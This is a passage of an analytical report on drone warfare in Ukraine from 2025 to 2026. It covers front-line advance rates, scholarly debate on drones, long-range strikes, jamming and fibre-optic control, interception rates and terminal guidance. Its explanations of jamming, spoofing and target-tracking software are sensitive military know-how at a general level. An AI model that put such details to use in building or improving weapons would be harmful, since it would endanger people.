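Russian forces took 14 months to advance from the south-eastern edge of Toretsk, a small Donbas town, to its north-western edge, which they reached by 1 August 2025. Over the next 313 days they moved about nine kilometres further, towards Kostiantynivka. The first Russian infiltrators entered that city in October 2025. By June 2026 Russian soldiers had infiltrated about an eighth of it, after missing what Ukrainian officials described as a May deadline. Moscow announced the city's capture in July, but Russian troops were still attacking in the area every day in November. The average rate of advance differed by only about five metres a day between the two stages, although both armies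 had far more drones in the second.

CSIS notes that the Pokrovsk offensive moved more slowly than the Allies did at the Somme in 1916, where artillery and machine guns held back the attackers. The slow pace alone therefore doesn't prove that drones held back the Russians.

Russian forces advanced 15 metres a day at Chasiv Yar and 297 at Huliaipole, with much the same drones. ISW attributes the faster pace at Huliaipole to open fields, small settlements and the direction the defences faced. Ukraine had built its lines there to face south, and the Russians came from the north-east and east. Terrain, fortifications and the number of defenders clearly still have a large effect on how fast an army advances.

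Monthly rates are less reliable than yearly ones. ISW measured Russia's advance at 8.8 square kilometres a day in October 2025 and 21 in November, the fastest month of that year, but much of the increase was probably a correction to the map. ISW recorded more than half of November's gain in a single week, when it redrew its line to match reports from Ukrainian military sources and local media. Its staff told Russia Matters, a project at Harvard, that there had been no sudden push (Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Nov. 26, 2025* (2025)). DeepState's figure for the same week was less than 40% of ISW's. Averaged over October and November, the Russian advance was about 15 square kilometres a day, the same as in December.

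### Ukraine's lead in 2026

Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had closed the drone gap in 2025 and that this partly explained its gains. Several things then went wrong for Russia. Early in 2026 its units lost nearly all access to Starlink, which gives drone crews a fast satellite internet link that is very hard to jam. Russia also lowered the entry standards of Rubicon, its best drone formation, to expand it, and took drone units away from ordinary brigades to build a separate drone force. Meanwhile, Ukraine got better at finding Russian infiltrators. In June Syrskyi, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, claimed an advantage of 1.5 to 1 in FPV drones.

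Russia's advance slowed early in the year. In January the land it took fell by half, while the number of its assaults fell by only 4%, by DeepState's count. In October Russia took about 140 square kilometres and lost 167, its second monthly net loss in a row, according to ISW's figures in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026). Counting ground that Russian infiltrators had entered but did not control, the net loss was 76 square kilometres instead of 27.

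ISW's small net gain for Russia in November is the 196 square kilometres that Russia took or consolidated, less the ground that Ukraine retook. Russian soldiers had already infiltrated more than a third of the land ISW credited to Russia that month in earlier months. The Finnish analysts of the Black Bird Group found a net Russian loss of 88 square kilometres for November and 257 over three months (Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). The two November estimates differ by roughly 100 square kilometres, which along a 1,200-kilometre front is a strip less than 100 metres wide. It is often unclear who holds such a strip, because small groups from both armies hide among each other's positions.

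The front has moved relatively little, while Russian casualties for each square kilometre gained have risen sharply. ISW calculated from Ukrainian casualty figures that Russia lost 78 soldiers killed or wounded for each square kilometre it seized in 2025. In November 2026 Ukraine's General Staff reported a record 68,104 Russian casualties, about 350 for each square kilometre taken. Ukraine may overstate Russian casualties, but it would have to overstate them more than four times as much as in 2025 to account for the whole rise.

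Drones may therefore affect the front line mainly by depleting the attacking force. Lee said that Russian tactics rely on a large advantage in manpower. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, observed that infiltration now works only where Russia can send in men almost continuously, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. Russian budget data are consistent with Ukraine's claim that drones alone remove soldiers faster than Russia recruits them. The investigative outlet Vazhnye Istorii calculated from the data that 71,200 people received army signing bonuses in the first quarter of 2026, or about 24,000 a month. Around Dobropillia, attacks fell from 30 a day in October to 17 in November.

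Better drones have not helped Ukraine retake much land. At its pace from March to November, Ukraine would need about 300 years to recover everything Russia holds, though nobody expects that pace to stay constant. Ukraine is short of infantry, and its soldiers have to cross the same kind of ground as Russia's when they attack.

Syrskyi has warned against reading too much into the results of 2026. He told The Times in June that he could not say unequivocally that the war was nearing a turning point. Earlier that month he had said that Russia was studying Ukraine's methods and adapting, and that the results must not lead Ukraine to relax. The record supports his caution, since Russia had caught up only a year before with fibre-optic drones and Rubicon. In early December Jomini of the West estimated an 80 to 95% probability that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had culminated, meaning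 it had run out of strength to continue. But Russian troops were still 1.4 kilometres from one of the two main roads out of Dobropillia, and by ISW's count they took 40% more ground in November than in October.

### Do drones favour the defender?

One argument that drones favour the defender is that a defender can stay in a dugout while an attacker has to cross open ground, so anything that makes exposure more dangerous hurts the attacker more. Euromaidan Press cites reports that 60 to 70% of Russian soldiers on unarmoured or dismounted assaults become casualties before they reach Ukrainian lines. CSIS concluded that the war has largely favoured the defender, though it also credits trenches, mines and other barriers. Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau judged that drones make the war more dynamic at the tactical level but reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough (AzVision's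 *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026), a reprint from Politico). The Bureau also concluded that Western support would decide the war, which suits Latvia because it wants that support to continue. But the movement of the front since 2024 fits the Bureau's judgement about breakthroughs.

The opposing argument is that drones also extend the attacker's reach. ISW describes the method Russia used in its faster advance of 2025. For months, drones attacked the roads, railways and bridges behind a sector, so fewer supplies and replacements reached the defenders. Rubicon crews and glide bombs targeted the Ukrainian drone operators. Infantry began to infiltrate only after these attacks. Syrskyi himself said that Russia's concentration of fibre-optic drones with ranges of more than 20 kilometres had made its capture of Siversk possible. In January 2026, Russian crews were using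 cheap fixed-wing drones with Starlink terminals to hit vehicles on highways 25 to 100 kilometres or more behind the front (ISW, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 29, 2026*).

Each argument is right about one part of an offensive. Drones help an attacker isolate a position, but infantry then have to walk into it, which exposes them to the defender's drones. The outcome depends on whether the defender still has drones and crews when the infantry arrive. Russia advanced where it had driven off the crews or bad weather had grounded the drones. Ukraine's 1.5 to 1 lead is too small to show what would happen if one side had nearly all the drones. Wars in which one side controlled the air come closer to that case, and a later section covers them.

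The defender's advantage also depends on how willing the attacker is to take losses. If 65% of attackers fall on the way, about 29 must set out for ten to arrive. Few armies would accept such losses among their soldiers for long. Twenty-nine ground robots at $24,000 each would cost about $700,000, which is less than the price of many single missiles. But a robot is easier to see than a crouching man and gets stuck more easily, so losses could be much higher. A defender with cheap FPV drones could still destroy the robots for a fraction of their price.

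### Evolution or "precise mass"

Scholars were debating whether drones had transformed war before the kill zone reached its present depth. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues argued that they had not. They saw air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones also have to hide. Air defences and electronic warfare could defeat the drones of the time, so an army still needed skill and supporting forces to use them well.

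Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023) that firepower has been growing more lethal for more than a century, and that armies have responded by spreading out, digging in and building defences in depth. In Ukraine, he argued, attacks failed against deep, well-prepared defences and succeeded against thin ones, as in earlier wars. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly concluded in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) that drones had made it harder to concentrate forces and achieve surprise, but that both sides adapted too quickly for either to keep a decisive advantage.

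Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, argued in *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024) that armies used to choose between a few accurate, expensive weapons and many inaccurate, cheap ones. Commercial electronics and software have removed much of that tradeoff, and even states with modest budgets can now make accurate weapons in large numbers.

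Events since 2025 have weakened part of the sceptics' case. Calcara and colleagues wrote mostly about larger, reusable aircraft, which a good air defence can make too costly to fly, but an army that makes millions of small drones can afford to lose most of them. Plichta tested this in *Precise Mass in Action*, a study in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute. He looked at Ukraine's long-range attack drones between June 2022 and January 2025 and found that they did Russia severe harm even though air defences could shoot them down. He criticised earlier research for concentrating on a few types of drone and assuming that defenders could easily bring them down.

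The sceptics' account of the ground war has held up better. The twentyfold difference in speed of advance between Chasiv Yar and Huliaipole is roughly what Biddle's argument predicts, because the attackers moved fastest where the defences faced the wrong way. Pettyjohn's point about concentration describes the front of 2026 even better than that of 2024. The two positions are also less opposed than their labels suggest, since Horowitz explains who can afford accurate firepower and Biddle explains why firepower alone doesn't break a prepared defence. Cheap drones have changed how soldiers die in Ukraine but so far have not made it easier for either army to break through.

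### Strikes on supplies and oil

In 2026 Ukraine also put much more effort into "middle strikes", attacks on targets between 20 and 200 kilometres behind the front. Zelensky said in early May that Ukraine was making twice as many strikes beyond 20 kilometres as in March. The Centre for Information Resilience, a British investigative organisation, tracked attacks on nearly 80 Russian air-defence and electronic-warfare systems in March and April, an increase of 300%. Not all of these systems will have been destroyed, but each one Russia loses makes the next raid easier.

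The clearest effect of the strikes is that Russia has to carry supplies further. Dmytro Putiata, the Ukrainian drone operator, said that Russia used to keep its depots and command posts 60 to 80 kilometres from the front and had moved them back to 100 or 120. A truck that starts 110 kilometres away instead of 70 drives over 50% further for each load and is under attack for more of the way. Putiata also claimed that some Russian units had cut their diesel use by up to 20%. In May a Russian war correspondent predicted that logistics would collapse within months unless Russia acted urgently. Russia was still supplying daily attacks at the end of November, so the strikes have made supply slower and more expensive but have not stopped it.

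Strikes deep inside Russia show a similar pattern. Reuters estimated that Ukrainian attacks on ports, refineries and pipelines forced Russia to cut oil production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April 2026. But Russian oil revenue was higher than a year earlier, because the war in Iran had raised the world price and the United States had temporarily waived some sanctions. The attacks affected fuel supplies more directly, and by June some Russian regions and parts of occupied Ukraine were running short. Ukraine also has to hit some targets again. In late 2025, May 2026 and June 2026, it struck a factory in Cheboksary that makes navigation equipment for Shahed drones and missiles. The repeated attacks suggest that the earlier strikes did not close the factory for long.

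Russia has tested the same idea on Ukraine on a larger scale. It launched more than 54,000 long-range drones and 1,900 missiles in 2025. By January 2026 Ukraine's energy system could meet only 60% of national demand, and Kyiv had long blackouts. Ukraine's army kept fighting, and its factories made more drones in 2026 than in any earlier year. In the first week of December 2026 Russia attacked the Dnipro bridges in Kyiv and cut transport between the two halves of the city for several hours. Neither country has bombed the other into giving up, although both have paid heavily for the damage and for air defence.

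### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine carried out its most famous drone raid on 1 June 2025. Its security service, the SBU, had smuggled small drones into Russia and hidden them under the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks. The trucks parked near several air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The roofs opened by remote control, and 117 drones flew out to attack the long-range bombers that Russia uses to launch cruise missiles. Pilots in Ukraine steered the drones using Russian mobile phone networks.

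The SBU claimed that the raid hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in damage. American officials thought it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Even the lower figure is a serious loss, because Russia no longer builds the main types of bomber that were hit. The raid also forced Russia to guard bases that it had thought were out of reach.

Ukraine's June attack on Russian bombers did not stop the bombardment of Ukraine. Three months later, on the night of 6 September, Russia launched 810 drones and 13 missiles, its largest strike of the year. Ground crews launch Shahed-type drones, so losing bombers did not reduce the number Russia could launch. Russia could also fire missiles from the ground, ships and its remaining aircraft.

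Spiderweb showed that cheap drones can destroy some of a major power's most valuable weapons if they start close enough. But getting them that close required about 18 months of planning and people inside Russia who assembled the cabins, hired the trucks and sent them out.

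## What field observation shows about jamming, fibre-optic control and interception

Both armies in Ukraine keep finding ways to stop each other's drones, and they usually adapt to each other's defences within months. Drone crews, engineers and visiting researchers have described this contest in some detail. They can often see why an attack failed, which official counts of verified hits don't record. But most of them know only a few units or a short stretch of the front.

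### How jamming and spoofing work

A pilot who flies a drone by radio depends on a control link, which carries commands to the drone, and a video link, which sends back the camera's picture. Many drones also use satellite positioning, such as GPS, to navigate or hover. Cheap FPV drones usually don't use it, so the pilot steers by landmarks and by directions from a navigator who watches the video.

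Jamming the control link means drowning out the pilot's signal at the drone's receiver. The defender has an advantage because a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 100 metres from a jammer on the truck it is attacking, the jammer's signal reaches it 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's at equal transmitting power. A small jammer can therefore protect a vehicle, though only over a short distance. To jam the video link, the jammer has to overpower the drone's transmitter at the pilot's antenna, which is usually kilometres away. If it succeeds, the drone still responds to the controls, but the pilot can't see where it is going.

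Satellite navigation signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam. A transmitter can also imitate them, which is called spoofing, and make the drone calculate a false position and fly off course. Spoofing a control link is harder because the sender has to imitate the pilot's transmitter, and encryption can prevent that. Early FPV drones sent unencrypted analogue video. One of Molloy's interviewees described tuning a receiver to a drone's frequency, watching its video and working out which target it was approaching. A strong transmitter on the same frequency could in principle also show the pilot a false picture. Many drone makers have since moved to digital video that hops between frequencies, which is much harder to intercept.

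### One unit's record of failed attacks

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of why FPV attacks fail. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. The last row of the table is 100% minus the sum of his figures.

| Outcome | Share of flights |
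|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target, but the warhead failed | About 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | About 3% |
| Lost to interference from other drones | At least 3% |
| Pilot error, dead batteries and other causes | About 10% |

Jamming was the largest cause of failure, but removing it would not have made the drones reliable. If the flights lost to enemy jamming had succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 62%. The 43% also leaves out missions the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or interference, and with those included the success rate was 20 to 30%. About a quarter of the drones could not take off because of a fault, and few could see at night, which lasts 14 hours in a Ukrainian winter.

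Other weapons, usually mortars or bombs from reusable drones, had already hit most of the team's targets. Fewer than one in ten of the team's attacks required an FPV drone. This makes it more likely that the video counts credit FPV drones with some of the casualties mortars caused. An FPV flight cost about $500 and took 15 minutes from request to strike, while a mortar shell cost less than $100 and a good crew could fire within five minutes. Jajcay advised NATO armies to buy mortars first.

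His figures come from one team using cheap radio drones in a heavily contested sector, and his commanders sometimes ordered flights into known jamming. Better units probably had higher success rates. But he had no obvious reason to understate his own team's success, and OSW's estimate that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets also suggests a low success rate.

The drones have also improved since Jajcay left. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that terminal guidance, which reached FPV drones on a large scale in 2025, has largely solved the jamming problem he described. The next section examines that claim. The other response to jamming was to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable.

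### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands as pulses of light through a glass thread about as thin as a hair. A jammer transmits radio energy, which the thread doesn't pick up. The drone also gives off no control or video signal for the enemy to detect. It can keep flying behind hills, inside buildings and down into basements, where a radio drone loses its connection to the pilot. Some crews land theirs beside a road and wait for a vehicle, since a drone without a radio transmitter uses less power.

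Fibre-optic control has drawbacks. The spool's weight reduces the explosives a drone can carry and makes it less agile. The cable can snag on trees, and it may tangle if the pilot circles or doubles back. Several pilots whom Jajcay met refused to use fibre for these reasons. Soldiers in Kursk, a Russian border region that Ukraine invaded in August 2024, saw Russian fibre-optic drones slow down among the trees and shot them down. Around Pokrovsk, so much discarded cable covered the ground that it wound around the wheels and tracks of vehicles.

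Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (January 2026) reported shortages, faulty drones and broken connections. It quoted a soldier whose unit had taken risks to haul defective drones away and fetch working ones.

Ukraine has nevertheless moved heavily towards fibre-optic drones. Its procurement agency delivered 374,000 of them in 2025 and, by April, more than 92% as many in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Average monthly deliveries therefore rose from about 31,000 to more than 85,000. Russia was making more than 50,000 a month by September 2025, according to a Russian manufacturer cited in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025).

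Estimates of the share of all drones that are controlled by fibre-optic cable vary widely. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) put it higher for Ukraine than for Russia in April 2026, while The Kyiv Independent wrote a few weeks later that Ukraine relied far less on cable than Russia did. The highest figure, from Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), covers only Ukraine's National Guard, which includes some of the country's best-equipped drone units.

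| Period | Range | Share of use |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 7 km in spring, 20 km by summer (Russian drones) | About 12% of FPV drones delivered to Ukraine's army |
| January 2026 | 15–25 km, typical for both sides | No more than 15% of drones, by one Ukrainian unit's account |
| April 2026 | Up to 50 km in some cases | 32% of Ukrainian and 24% of Russian drones (StrategyPage) |
| Mid-2026 | 40–50 km reported, up to 65 km for Russia | No figure |
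| September 2026 | No figure | 70% in Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth |

The 12% is 374,000 fibre-optic drones divided by the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine expected its army to receive in 2025. The April range comes from the Royal United Services Institute's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026).

The price of fibre-optic cable rose from about $4 to $30 a kilometre after the spring of 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian state outlet Vesti (Николаев (2026), in *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине*). At that price, twenty kilometres of cable would cost $600 instead of $80, more than a complete radio drone at $350. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* links the price to the construction of AI data centres, which need the same material. Russia makes some of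 its own cable and buys in bulk, while hundreds of Ukrainian firms and middlemen buy separately.

Fibre-optic drones seem to have mattered most in Kursk. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that a disproportionate share of the fibre-optic strikes in videos published by Russian bloggers took place there. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, many of them supply trucks and personnel carriers, and withdrew in March 2025 after seven months. The videos show only successful strikes, and Russia also attacked with guided bombs and large numbers of infantry, so it is unclear how much of the outcome was due to fibre-optic drones. Kursk is still the clearest case of a new kind of drone helping to drive an army off ground it held.

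### Nets, guns and attacks on crews

Soldiers who can't jam a drone have to stop it physically. One Ukrainian told Molloy that hunting shotguns were in great demand, because hitting a small object 300 metres away and moving at 60 kilometres an hour is nearly impossible with an assault rifle. A shotgun spreads its pellets, which makes a hit more likely, but only within a few tens of metres, and a drone at that speed covers 50 metres in three seconds.

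Crews weld metal cages onto vehicles so that a drone explodes before it reaches the hull. Ukraine has also hung nets over its supply roads. In the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects*, the head of the Donetsk regional administration said nets were going up along several highways. He also said that Russian drones fully controlled some of those roads and that aid was hard to deliver, so nets evidently reduce the danger but do not remove it.

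Killing the pilot is often more effective than stopping the drone. Russia's Rubicon units target jamming equipment as well as drone crews, according to *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a RUSI paper. Ukrainian teams now place their antennas and ground stations away from the pilot because the signals draw fire. Fibre-optic control removes those signals, but the pilot must stay within the cable's length of the target. If software replaced the pilot, there would be no pilot near the front to attack.

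Both armies also use drones to shoot down drones. According to Molloy, Ukrainians first destroyed a fixed-wing drone with an FPV in February 2024. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported that the country's forces neutralised more than 43,000 small battlefield drones in October 2026 (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026). Strike drone pilots often can't find a target without reconnaissance drones, so destroying reconnaissance drones also protects soldiers from strike drones.

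### Interceptors over Ukraine

Ukraine stops most Russian long-range drones with guns, jammers, fighter aircraft, helicopters and interceptor drones. During the attack of 13 and 14 May 2026, Russia launched 1,567 drones and Ukraine's air force reported stopping 94% of them. Beskrestnov, the radio specialist, then advising the defence minister, said interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of the drones shot down.

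The Sting, one of the most successful interceptors, costs about $2,300, and the cheapest Shahed costs about $35,000. Even if it took six Stings to destroy one Shahed, they would cost about $13,800, less than half the Shahed's price. Crews and radars add to the cost. Molloy reports that interceptors work poorly without radar because their pilots struggle to find a distant target in darkness or fog.

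The defence also needs many people and a lot of territory. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) explains that each gun or interceptor team covers only a small area, so a drone is unlikely to pass near any particular team. Ukraine makes the system work by placing teams in deep belts behind the front and the borders. A country attacked by surprise, or one with little territory behind its borders, would not have those belts.

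Interception rates fell during 2025 and recovered in the spring of 2026. Most published rates, including those in Welsch's monthly *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (2026), are based on the air force's own reports. The 2025 rates below come from earlier issues of that monitor, as reported by the trade publication Unmanned Airspace and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. The December and March figures come from Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026). The November counts are the General Staff's, from h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

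| Period | Type of drone | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | All long-range | 98% | Unmanned Airspace |
| October 2025 | All long-range | 80% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| December 2025 | All long-range | 80.2% | Kossov |
| March 2026 | All long-range | 90% | Kossov |
| June 2026 | All long-range | 90.1% | Welsch |
| September 2026 | Jet-powered | About 55% | Fenbert |
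| 22–28 November 2026 | Jet-powered | 77% | h.ua |
| 22–28 November 2026 | All others | 91% | h.ua |

Fenbert (2026) cites Zelensky for the September figure in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. The rates for all drones include decoys, which Russia sends to use up ammunition and distract the defenders. Shooting down a decoy raises the interception rate, even though the decoy has served its purpose by using up an interceptor. Damage counts are a useful check. Welsch recorded 571 drones that got through in June and 485 objects hit, so most of those drones did reach something.

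Jet-powered drones, which fly much faster than the propeller-driven Shahed, caused the drop in September. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, who had succeeded Syrskyi as commander-in-chief, said that Ukraine was stopping at least 80% of the jets and 95 to 100% of ordinary Shaheds. The Shahed figure is higher than the 91% his General Staff had just reported, but the 91% also covers other types of drone.

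Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jet drones and that air-to-air missiles were running short. If that share held in the last week of November, F-16s destroyed about 350 jet drones that week. By summer, they had destroyed well over 2,500 drones in about two years. RUSI had already called the use of fighters against slower drones unsustainable, because aircraft can fly only a limited number of hours between major overhauls.

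The interception rate recovered, but more drones got through. About 325 got through in the last week of November, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). At that rate, about 1,400 would get through in a month, more than twice as many as in June.

### Ukraine's drones over Russia

Russia's defences stop a larger share of Ukraine's long-range weapons. *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), a RUSI paper drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian military data, found that about 10 drones in a salvo of 100 to 150 reach a well-defended target. Over the whole campaign, less than 10% of Ukrainian munitions reached a target, and fewer still did significant damage. In August 2026 Jack Watling of RUSI estimated that 5 to 9% were getting through, according to *Ukraine uses saturation tactics against Russian air defences* (2026).

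The drones in such a salvo cost between $20,000 and $80,000 each, so Ukraine spends between $200,000 and $1.2 million for every one that arrives. The attacks are still worthwhile, because many targets are undefended and a small warhead can set an oil refinery on fire. To hit hardened targets, Ukraine has often had to send more than 100 drones along one route to exhaust the defenders' ammunition, then follow with cruise missiles or larger drones. Ukraine made three times as many long-range attacks in July 2026 as in January, so it would have made more hits even with a slightly lower success rate.

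The same RUSI paper shows how defenders learn. When Ukraine received American guided rockets in the summer of 2022, almost 70% of them hit their targets. The rate fell to about 30% in 2023 and 2024 and often to about 8% in 2025, as Russian crews learned to track and shoot down the rockets. Ukraine could raise the rate again by combining weapons, intelligence and jamming, but that took preparation and slowed the pace of its strikes.

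### How long an advantage lasts

In 2023, FPV pilots on both sides mostly used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz, so a jammer needed to cover only those. During 2024 and 2025, the drones began using frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Armies then needed many more jammers, and Molloy reports that coverage along the front still has gaps. The wider range only partly protected radio drones, since Jajcay's team was losing 31% of its flights to jamming in the same period.

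Fibre-optic drones appeared while the two sides were still competing over radio frequencies. Ukrainians copied the Russian version a week after Beskrestnov documented it in March 2024. One manufacturer told Molloy that a Ukrainian company had built such a drone as early as 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. But Ukraine did not receive fibre-optic drones at the rate Russia had reached in 2025 until early 2026. By then terminal guidance software, which can finish an attack after the radio link fails, had spread through the FPV force.

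The table compares the radio and fibre stages with other advantages in this war. The times are approximate because weapons rarely become common or useless on a particular day. The Starlink dates come from the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's quest to intensify the theater-wide battlefield air interdiction campaign* (2026).

| Advantage | Start | What reduced it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
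| Ukraine's guided rockets | Summer 2022 | Russian air defence, by 2023 | 6–18 months |
| FPV drones on two radio bands (both sides) | 2023 | Jamming, then a move to new frequencies from 2024 | About a year |
| Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones | March 2024 | Ukrainian deliveries at scale, early 2026 | Almost two years |
| Starlink on Russian strike drones | January 2026 | SpaceX blocked Russian users on 1 February | About a month |
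| Ukraine's interceptors against Shaheds | March 2026 | Jet-powered drones, by July | About four months |
| Russia's jet-powered drones | June 2026 | Better interception by late November | Five months, only partly countered |

Working out a counter usually took much less time than supplying it. Ukraine copied the fibre-optic drone in a week and then spent almost two years getting enough cable, working spools and trained pilots. Makers of long-range drones need four to six weeks for a major modification, according to Molloy. The Starlink case was faster because one company could switch off the service without any new equipment at the front.

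Ukraine also lost time to slow decisions. Its military intelligence published a picture of a jet-powered Geran-3 on 16 September 2025 (reproduced in Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*). Nine months later, Russia began launching jet-powered drones by the hundred. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to prepare. In October, manufacturers were still refining interceptors that could catch the jets.

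These intervals come from two human organisations that adapt at roughly the same speed, so they can't show whether people would keep up with a much faster opponent. An AI that rewrote its drones' software every day could change their routes and tactics before defenders had finished distributing a countermeasure. It would gain less from changes that required new engines or cable, because factories would still need time to make them. Some defences, such as nets, also work much the same whether a person or a program is steering the drone.

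Jamming could favour automated forces. Jajcay noticed that Russian units limited how often they jammed because their own drones couldn't fly while the jammers were on. A fleet that needed no radio links could jam all the time and ground only the drones that people flew by radio, although its own drones couldn't then coordinate by radio.

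## What trials and combat reports show about drones that find their own targets

By late 2026 software was flying the last few hundred metres of many Ukrainian drone attacks, but people still chose most of the targets. This terminal guidance spread because jamming kept cutting pilots off from their drones shortly before the strike. The evidence for drones that pick their own targets is much thinner, consisting mainly of reports about a Russian model that appeared in 2025 and one developer's account of a Ukrainian test in 2024.

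The word "autonomous" causes some of the confusion. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews, Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Ukrainians often use the word for any unmanned vehicle, or for one that can navigate by itself. The US Department of Defense reserves "autonomous weapon" for systems that, once activated, select and attack targets by themselves. Very few of the drones that news reports call autonomous would meet that definition.

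### Who does what in an attack

In a drone attack, people or software must navigate to the area, detect an object, identify it, choose whether to attack it, strike it and assess the result. Software can do some of these steps and people the rest. The table compares four kinds of drone. The information on FPV drones comes mostly from *Smart weapons*, an article by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The information on mid-range drones, which hit targets more than 50 kilometres behind the front, comes from Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026), and the information on the Russian drone comes from the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

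| Step | Ordinary FPV drone | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Ukrainian mid-range drone with AI | Russian swarm drone, as reported in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Detect | Reconnaissance crews, helped by software that scans their video | The same, and software may outline objects on the pilot's screen | Software | Software |
| Identify | People | Pilot | Software, looking for a designated type of equipment or structure | Software |
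| Choose | People | Pilot | People, according to the ministry | Software |
| Strike | Pilot | Software, for roughly the last 500 metres | Software | Software |
| Assess | People, from drone video | People, from drone video | People, if another drone or satellite sees the target | Not reported |

Mid-range drones have the most automation of any type that Ukraine openly describes. Before the flight, a program plans a route around Russian air defences, using the terrain, the gaps in radar coverage and the estimated range of each launcher. In flight, the drone works out its position by matching landmarks in its camera view to stored satellite images, so jamming or spoofing satellite navigation doesn't throw it off course. Near the target, it locks on when it recognises the "designated" equipment or structure. At an air-defence site, it picks out the launcher or radar and steers into a dive.

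The ministry says that a person always decides on the target. How much that person decides depends on what "designated" means. If a reconnaissance drone has photographed a particular launcher and an officer has ordered an attack on it, the software only finds a target that a person chose. If the officer has told the drone to attack any launcher in a given area, the software chooses which one to hit, if any. In the second case, the drone would be an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The ministry's published description fits both cases.

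### How terminal guidance follows a target

The pilot of a drone with terminal guidance flies it close enough to see the target and marks the target on the screen. Software on the drone then finds the marked object in each new camera image and steers the drone towards it.

The simplest way to find an object again is to store the patch of pixels that the pilot marked and search the next picture for the patch that resembles it most. The software has to keep updating the stored patch, because the object looks larger and changes shape as the drone approaches. The software steers by tracking how the object moves in the picture. If the object gets bigger without drifting to one side, the drone is on a collision course. If it drifts, the software turns the drone until the drift stops. This also works against a moving vehicle, because the drone flies towards the point where the vehicle will be.

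Once the software has locked on to a target, the drone needs no radio link. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is when a jammer on the target is most effective. In that time a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels 200 metres, so a drone that lost its link and kept flying straight would usually miss.

A system that matches pixels can drift onto the wrong thing when the target passes through a shadow or behind a tree. In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Newer systems use a neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled pictures what a vehicle looks like, so they can find the target again when it reappears. In the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of the Ukrainian company The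 Fourth Law, said this was among the biggest changes in his software, which runs on a guidance module that costs about $70.

The basic method is not very advanced. The Kyiv Independent compares it to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera, and Azhnyuk has called his drones "sort of calculators". NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by his company in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot picked out a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. Once the drone locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use this model.

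### How searching for a target differs

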